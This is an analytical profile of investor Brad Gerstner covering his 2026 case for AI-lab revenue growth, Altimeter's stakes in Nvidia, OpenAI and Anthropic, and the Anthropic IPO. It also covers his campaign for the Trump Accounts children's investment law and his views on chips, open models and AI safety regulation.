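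The labs use this revenue to rent computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The cloud companies build data centres to rent them out, so they can keep building only if the labs and other tenants can pay. The cloud companies' capital spending goes to the makers of chips and other equipment, and Gerstner said it becomes free cash flow for those suppliers almost dollar for dollar. A revenue shortfall at the labs would therefore eventually reduce sales at suppliers such as Nvidia.

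Gerstner put the combined run-rate revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at about $100 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. He said the total had to reach at least $180 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2026 for the investment case to hold. After that it would have to climb to $450 billion, then $800 billion, and eventually close to $1 trillion.

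Growing from $100 billion in mid-September to $180 billion by December 31 requires adding about $23 billion of run-rate revenue a month. Anthropic's growth that spring gives some idea of how hard that is. 许 reports Gerstner's figures for the company as monthly revenue of $2 billion in January, $4 billion in February and $11 billion in March. But $11 billion a month would be $132 billion a year, and according to Podcast Digest's *The $4 trillion question* (2026), the run rate Anthropic had announced by June was only $47 billion. The figures make sense if they are monthly additions to run-rate revenue, which was about $9 billion before the surge. On that reading, the three companies together needed to add about twice as much every month as Anthropic added in March.

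Gerstner called the labs' monthly figure the most important number in the market and said he might buy more shares if it stayed near $8 billion. If the $8 billion is also an addition to run-rate revenue and covers all three companies combined, the total would reach only about $128 billion by year-end. If he meant $8 billion per company, the total would reach about $184 billion and just pass his test.

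Growth had already disappointed investors once, in the summer, when Anthropic reported a run rate of about $65 billion, below the $75 billion the market had expected. Technology shares stopped rising. Investors also worried that free, openly available models were catching up.

Gerstner thinks demand is large enough in the long run. He estimates that $1.2 trillion of yearly AI revenue would be only 4 percent of what the world spends on knowledge work, advertising, software and business processes. That implies a market of $30 trillion, about what the American economy produces in a year. The percentage seems small mainly because he defines the market so broadly, and it is little help in predicting how fast customers will switch.

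The June BG2 episode had compared $1.5 trillion of AI capital spending with $300 billion of revenue. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses $300 billion of value a year. The revenue would cover that loss but leave nothing for electricity, staff or profit.

Gurley, Gerstner's former co-host, has warned that some revenue in the AI industry may be circular, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. A chipmaker can invest in a lab that then spends the money on its chips, so sales rise without any new money from customers. Gerstner's test partly avoids this by starting with what customers pay the labs, but it would still count payments from start-ups that are spending investors' money.

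Power may limit the labs' growth too. Gerstner expected about 25 gigawatts of new computing capacity worldwide in 2027. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast 43 gigawatts. Gerstner thought Patel had overlooked slow permits, queues for grid connections and shortages of equipment and skilled workers. He believed 25 gigawatts would be enough for the labs to meet their revenue targets.

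Company profits had risen about 26 percent that year, faster than share prices, so Gerstner did not think the market was a bubble like the one in 2000. But chip companies accounted for about 70 percent of the Nasdaq index's gain. He said that between 2023 and 2025 an investor only had to bet that AI would be huge. By 2026 everyone knew that and prices reflected it, so he kept a "medium" position and warned against investing with borrowed money.

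### Google in 2005

Two months later, Gerstner sounded much surer about who would win. On November 16, he said on CNBC, "This is Google 2005," according to *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment* (Lange, 2026). He said Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling far ahead and would capture "the lion's share of the economic value".

Gerstner was using the same history as in 2023, but now he thought the period of AltaVistas was over. One problem with the comparison is that search produced one dominant company, while Gerstner was naming two. Lange points to Google as another problem. Its cloud revenue had risen 103 percent to $31 billion, and its Gemini AI had reached a billion users.

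Gerstner also announced that Altimeter was ordering $5 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, more than five times its largest previous IPO order. The order followed the lesson he had drawn from Google, to wait for the listing and then buy heavily, except that Altimeter already owned Anthropic shares.

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares, and the company sold the rest. The $81.3 billion sale was the largest IPO ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, up 34 percent, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At the IPO price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 23 times its summer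 run-rate revenue.

Altimeter probably received much less than the $5 billion of stock it ordered. Gerstner said investors had asked for 10 to 20 times the shares on offer, according to 财联社's *超级IPO，遭疯抢* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the banks had cut every order by the same proportion, Altimeter would have received $250 million to $500 million. Banks usually favour large long-term investors, so its share may have been bigger, but investors also tend to ask for more than they expect to get.

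### What Altimeter owned

Altimeter's investments have broadly followed Gerstner's public arguments. It began buying Nvidia in late 2022, was an early backer of Cerebras, and became a large shareholder in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He has not given the size of either stake. Altimeter's 13F filings during 2026 also showed it selling Alphabet, Google's parent company, and buying Tesla. Selling Alphabet fits his view that the two labs would take most of the profits.

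The filings also listed a put option on chip shares, which gains value when the shares fall. Altimeter may have been betting against the industry or hedging the chip stocks it still owned, but a 13F doesn't show which.

Gerstner's public statements are hardest to match with Altimeter's trades in the case of Nvidia. On May 4, 2026, he said Nvidia would be the first company worth $10 trillion (Podcast Digest, *CNBC Scott Wapner with Brad Gerstner at Milken Global*, 2026). In June he said he had cut his overall market position from "large" to "medium-small" because he expected a pause before prices rose again (Podcast Digest, *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*). At the end of June, Altimeter still held 9.4 million Nvidia shares worth nearly $1.9 billion, about 19 percent of its listed holdings.

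Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, resigned as chief executive on November 12 after reports about his personal relationships. The next day, Gerstner and another investor, Gavin Baker, published a letter urging the board to take its time and leave open the possibility of Huang's return. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, described the two investors' firms as major shareholders and gave Altimeter's holding as of June, the latest the firm had disclosed.

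Three days later Gerstner said on CNBC that he had reduced Nvidia from a large position to a small one during the year. The board had therefore heard from a much smaller shareholder than the news reports implied. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, but Gerstner's influence on that decision is as doubtful as it was at Meta. An online petition for Huang purportedly had more than 100,000 signatures, and Elon Musk said he had signed it.

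Expecting a company to do well over many years is consistent with selling some of its shares after a large rise. Gerstner also gave reasons for caution, including new export rules and signs that AI companies could manage without CUDA, the Nvidia software that ties developers to its chips, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Brad Gerstner trims NVIDIA and bets $5 billion on Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But a viewer who bought Nvidia because of his May forecast would not have known when he was selling.

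### The conflict of interest

An investor who praises a company he has invested in can profit if listeners believe him. The effect can be stronger for a private company, because a good reputation helps raise the price of its next funding round, and stronger still just before an IPO. Gerstner's remarks about Anthropic came three days before its shares began trading. He stood to gain from a high price as an existing shareholder but wanted a low one as a buyer. Which interest was larger depends on how much he already held.

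Gerstner told CNBC's viewers, "We're major shareholders in both," referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. This disclosed his interest but not its size. Holding shares in both labs also gives him a financial reason not to criticise either. When asked in May which was ahead, he praised the recent work of each and said "Team America wins".

The usual defence of commentators who own shares in the companies they discuss is that they know more than other commentators and bear the consequences of their mistakes. Gerstner's career gives this some support. Altimeter studies companies closely before it buys, and it loses money and reputation when he is wrong. His shareholding probably also helped him get Altman and Nadella into the same conversation, where he asked the question that OpenAI's critics most wanted answered.

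But the defence works only while the investor still owns the shares, and the public learns of any sale late. A 13F can appear up to 45 days after the end of the quarter it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private for most of the time Gerstner was speaking about them, so his listeners had no filing where they could check what Altimeter held.

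## Gerstner's part in American economic and AI policy

In 2023 Gerstner founded Invest America, a non-profit campaign that asked Congress to give every newborn American an investment account with $1,000 in it. Congress enacted a version in July 2025 under the name Trump Accounts. Gerstner probably had more effect on this law than on anything Meta or Nvidia did. In 2020 he had helped start the Board Challenge, a campaign that asked companies to appoint a Black director within a year.

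### The campaign for Invest America

Gerstner says the idea came from his son Lincoln. Gerstner had opened investment accounts for both his sons when they were born, and Lincoln asked why other children did not get them, according to Skift's *Brad Gerstner on ‘Trump Accounts’ and the Travel Leaders*. Gerstner told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that he wanted to address the growing wealth gap and the loss of faith in capitalism among Americans under 40.

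Mirror Indy, an Indianapolis news site, reports that Gerstner first announced the idea in 2020. By October 2023 he had a definite plan, which he described to the investor Joe Lonsdale. The Treasury would put $1,000 into an account for each of the 3.7 million children born every year. He was also asking employers to add $1,000 for their workers' children. Rich Barton of Zillow, an old associate, called the employer contribution a "no-brainer", according to NBC New York's *The new plan to create a stock market portfolio for every child*. Gerstner said Microsoft, Dell and Uber were also receptive, but their representatives did not answer requests for comment.

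The idea of giving children savings accounts was much older than Gerstner's project. *The Economic Impact of Invest America Accounts* (Piwowar and Shapiro, 2025) counts 16 bills on the subject. The first, from a bipartisan group of senators in 1998, offered $1,000 at birth and $500 on each of the first five birthdays. The Charles Stewart Mott Foundation had spent 30 years and $35 million promoting such accounts, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$1,000 for Every Baby* (2025). Benita Melton, who directs Mott's education programme, said that Gerstner's project was the first to win support among investors and that he had spoken with several groups Mott funded.

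Gerstner's version was easier for Republicans to support. The money would go into stock index funds, the child would own the account, and families, employers and donors could add to it. Piwowar and Shapiro suggested that conservatives had perhaps seen the earlier plans as a new entitlement and would prefer one that made children shareholders.

In January 2024 he also hired Matt Lira, a Republican operative who had served in the Trump White House and advised two House majority leaders, to run the campaign, according to Axios' *New group pushes govt-funded investment accounts for all American kids* (2024). Lira planned to have the research and groundwork ready for a large bill that could include the proposal. Such a bill was likely in 2025 because parts of the 2017 tax law were about to expire.

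Some later accounts leave out this work. Sue Anne Gilroy, who had hired Gerstner as her deputy in Indiana, told Mirror Indy that he "didn't have lobbyists" and did it all himself. But Axios' *America's newborns to get $1,000 investment accounts* (2025) reports that he hired Lira to lead a lobbying effort. Pirate Wires wrote that no think tank was behind the idea, but *How We Can Make Universal Early Wealth Building Accounts a Reality* (Ewas, 2025) reports that the Aspen Institute hosted an event with Invest America in January 2025. The Milken Institute published Piwowar and Shapiro's paper two months later.

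Gerstner's most important recruit was Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas. Phil Hellmuth, a professional poker player, told Cruz about Invest America during a card game in April 2024, and Gerstner flew to Washington a few weeks later to pitch the plan, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). Cruz promoted it to other Republican senators and lobbied President Trump. By Cruz's account, Trump then told the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to put it in the House's tax bill. Balingit (2025) reported in *Trump wants $1,000 investment accounts to help newborn Americans* that Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, led the effort in the House.

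In a January post reproduced by Townhall (2026), Cruz said that he and Gerstner drafted the legislation. But in May he told a conference audience, "I wrote both of those provisions," meaning the accounts and a school-choice measure, according to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *Investing in Economic Mobility* (2026). At the same event, Gerstner said Cruz had led the drafting in the Senate, and Cruz called the provision for charitable gifts Gerstner's "brainchild".

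Gerstner devised this version of the plan, organised the campaign and persuaded employers and politicians to support it. Cruz got it into the bill, and Trump's backing made it very hard for Republicans to remove. Gerstner had also sought support from Democrats, and in November 2024 he named Senators Mark Warner and Cory Booker among the plan's champions. But the accounts became law as part of a tax and spending bill that no Democrat voted for.

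### How the accounts have worked

Citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can receive the $1,000, and other children under 18 can have an account without it. Families and employers can add up to $5,000 a year, including up to $2,500 tax-free from a parent's employer, and charitable gifts have no limit. At 18 the account becomes an individual retirement account, though its owner can also use the money for education, a first home or a new business.

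Trump Accounts opened in July 2026. Families contributed nearly $125 million in the first five days, and 60 percent of contributions were below $100 (Datoc, 2026, *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days*). Gerstner had predicted in May that 10 to 15 million accounts would be open by July 4. At the end of July, the administration counted 7 million (Bramwell, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*).

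The Treasury later opened accounts automatically for more than 60 million other children. A parent must still claim the account and separately request the $1,000. *60 million children got Trump Accounts* (Paudel, 2026) reports that parents claimed fewer than 1 percent of these accounts in the first week. According to a Wall Street Journal calculation cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000 by early December.

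The total in Trump Accounts had passed $9 billion by December 1, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). Friends and relatives had given just over $1 billion of that, the Treasury announced in Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026), and federal grants to 1.7 million children added $1.7 billion. The remaining $6.3 billion or so nearly matches the $6.25 billion that the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged to 25 million children. In late November Dell said that families had yet to claim over 90 percent of the gift, according to *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (Primack, 2026). If the total includes all of the Dells' money, the accounts that parents have claimed hold only about $3.4 billion.

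Primack blames a lack of advertising, a laborious sign-up process and Trump's unpopularity. He expects more parents to claim accounts in the coming tax season, when most major filing services will offer the option. Nearly a million claimed them over the Thanksgiving weekend, largely because SpaceX and Elon Musk had promised two SpaceX shares to every active account. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) describes the gift.

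Slow take-up is a particular problem for Gerstner's argument. He told the Hoover Institution that poor families save once they have an account, but that opening one for a child is too difficult. He called this the "cold start problem". Automatic accounts should have solved it, but parents have to learn that the account exists and then complete two more steps. EconoTimes mentions a similar grant in Maine that reached only about 40 percent of children while parents had to opt in.

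Gerstner has also pledged up to $100 million of his own money to give $250 to each Indiana child under five who has an account, which is enough for 400,000 children. He also said he would give $20 each to the first 2.5 million families that added $20 of their own, for a total of $50 million. In July 2026 he predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments within 12 months, according to *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B* (Bennett, 2026). The Dells' pledge, the largest at the time, was about 6 percent of that amount.

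### What $1,000 can become

Gerstner told the Hoover Institution that children would have $40,000 in their accounts by age 18. His figure depends on families adding money, and elsewhere in the interview he mentioned additions of $750 a year. If an account starts with $1,000, earns a yearly return *r* and receives *c* dollars at the end of each year, the balance at 18 is 1,000(1 + *r*)^18 + *c*[(1 + *r*)^18 − 1]/*r*.

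| Added each year | Balance at 18, earning 7% | Balance at 18, earning 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,400 | $5,600 |
| $750 | $28,900 | $39,800 |
| $5,000 | $173,400 | $233,600 |

Gerstner's $40,000 therefore depends on a 10 percent return and $13,500 from the family or other donors. With inflation at 3 percent, it would be worth about $23,000 in today's money.

His longer forecasts depend even more on the rate of return. At a White House event in June 2025, he said an account could pass $1 million in 50 years if $750 were added each year, according to California Insider. It would reach about $990,000 at a 10 percent return, but only $334,000 at 7 percent. In Piwowar and Shapiro's simulations, the original $1,000 grows to an average of $574,000 after 60 years, which implies a return of about 11 percent. At 7 percent, it would reach $58,000.

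### Baby bonds and the inequality objection

If shares return 7 percent, a child whose family adds nothing would have about $3,400 at 18, and one whose family contributes the maximum would have about 50 times as much. Darrick Hamilton, the economist who first proposed "baby bonds", told Balingit that the plan was "upside down" and would increase inequality. Madeline Brown of the Urban Institute, a Washington research group, also expected it to widen the gap between the richest and poorest families. She wanted regular federal deposits, with more for children from poorer families.

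Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley, both Democrats, have proposed something close to that. Their baby bonds would start every child with $1,000 and add as much as $2,000 a year, depending on family income. In the 2018 version of the bill, relatives could not contribute. One study of baby bonds used a 2 percent return, typical of government bonds. Even at that rate, a child who received the full amount for 18 years would have about $44,000, more than Gerstner's figure, without the family saving anything. The drawback is that the government would pay $37,000 for that child instead of $1,000.

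Gerstner replies that baby bonds are a government programme, whereas each family controls its own Invest America account. He and Cruz also expect employers and philanthropists to help children whose parents cannot save. The Dells limited their $250 gifts to children in areas where the median income is $150,000 or less. But $250 grows to only about $850 in 18 years at 7 percent, so closing the gap would take many more gifts.

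Gerstner also says that children with investment accounts are more likely to finish school, buy a home and start a business, and less likely to go to prison. Piwowar and Shapiro cite one study suggesting that minority children from low- and moderate-income families could be three times as likely to attend college. A difference that large is unlikely to come from $1,000 alone. Families who save tend to differ from others in ways that also affect whether their children go to college.

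Other critics said poor families needed help sooner. Shimica Gaskins of End Child Poverty California told Balingit that health care and food aid, which Congress was then preparing to cut, mattered more. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a research group, suggested savings accounts that families could draw on in an emergency. Gerstner wants the money to stay invested for at least 18 years because most of the growth comes late. That is sensible for an investor, but it means a family couldn't use the money to pay an urgent medical bill.

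His ambitions go beyond childhood savings. On a panel in May 2026, he praised Australia's compulsory retirement accounts and predicted that young Americans would one day ask to pay into their own accounts instead of Social Security, the public pension system. Cruz, also on the panel, said Trump Accounts already "are Social Security personal accounts". Gerstner complained that workers who die leave their children nothing from Social Security. Workers have no balance to pass on, but the system does pay benefits to their young children if they die. If younger workers' money went elsewhere, the government would still have to pay current pensioners.

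### Share ownership as an answer to AI

Jon Hartley of the Hoover Institution asked Gerstner how a believer in limited government could support the accounts. Gerstner called them a cheap "insurance policy" for capitalism. He feared that without wider share ownership, voters would turn to ideas such as universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

By May 2025 he was linking the plan to AI. He expected AI to displace workers and wanted people to own investments before the disruption grew worse, according to TBPN Digest's *Brad Gerstner makes the case for Invest America* (2025). A year later he told the Milken conference that AI was making parents anxious about their children's future, and that the accounts would help "hold the country together". He also presented them as an alternative to a proposed California wealth tax, which he opposed.

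This has some economic logic. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, people who own shares will recover part of what they lose in wages. But the first children to receive the $1,000 will turn 18 in 2043, and the accounts don't help an adult who loses a job before then. The amounts are also small. A fund of $40,000 paying out 4 percent a year yields $1,600, so replacing a $40,000 salary would take $1 million.

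### Chips and China

In his November 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Gerstner agreed with the purpose of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He put Taiwan's share of the advanced chip supply chain at 90 percent and considered that dangerous, given China's claim to the island. He was willing to see TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, receive tax breaks for building plants in Arizona. He also wanted it to expand in countries such as Mexico, Japan and India.

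He did not want the government to support Intel, which he called "a bad dying US manufacturer". He thought Intel's own choices had caused its decline and that governments are usually bad at picking winners. Hartley was more sympathetic to subsidies and thought they might be a reasonable second-best precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Intel's defenders can add that TSMC's headquarters and main research centres are in Taiwan, so its Arizona plants would still depend on the island. Tax breaks aimed at TSMC also favour one company, though its customers had already chosen it. The Trump administration backed Intel, taking a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025.

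Export controls on advanced chips sold to China also affect Gerstner's investments. When he cited new export rules in November 2026 as a reason for caution about Nvidia, he was judging the company's prospects, not whether the rules are wise. Supporters of the controls want to slow China's military and AI development. Opponents argue that the controls reduce American companies' sales and encourage China to build its own chip industry.

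### Open models and public stakes in AI companies

Gerstner objected to the Intel subsidy partly because he worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In July 2026 he applied the same reasoning to open AI models, which anyone can download and run. He sided with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, in warning that regulation could protect the largest developers from competition. Self-interest does not easily explain this position, since Altimeter owns large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which would benefit from limits on free rivals. The main counterargument is that open models are harder to keep safe, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

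The same month, he responded to proposals for the government to own part of the AI companies by saying that any such stakes must be voluntary and must go into accounts that citizens own. SpaceX's later gift to Trump Accounts meets both conditions, since the company chose to give the shares and the children will own them. But relying on gifts has limits, because the company decides how much to give, most adults get nothing, and children whose parents never claim an account miss out. A stake held by the Treasury could benefit everyone, but it would give politicians a financial interest in companies they are supposed to regulate.

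### AI safety rules

In September 2026 Gerstner called the latest "negativity" around AI a "political agenda", according to Insider Monkey's *Brad Gerstner Says Latest ‘Negativity’ Around AI is ‘Political Agenda’*. Investors were then considering safety warnings from technology executives, some of whom had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. On September 13 Wallstreetcn reported that Musk and Sam Altman had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI down worldwide. If Gerstner meant these warnings, he was attributing political motives to the heads of companies he had invested in.

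In the conference talk, however, he supported one form of oversight, Musk's proposal for peer review, which would presumably have AI developers or other experts examine one another's models. He expected policymaking to remain messy but to avoid extremes. He also listed regulation, electricity supply and interest rates among the main risks to AI's expansion, and said the market could fall if regulators delayed the labs' stock market listings.

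An advantage of peer review is that people who build advanced models are among the few who know how to test them. But they may go easy on one another, since they all want to release products. They could also use the reviews to delay a new competitor, which would be a form of the regulatory capture that Gerstner opposes.
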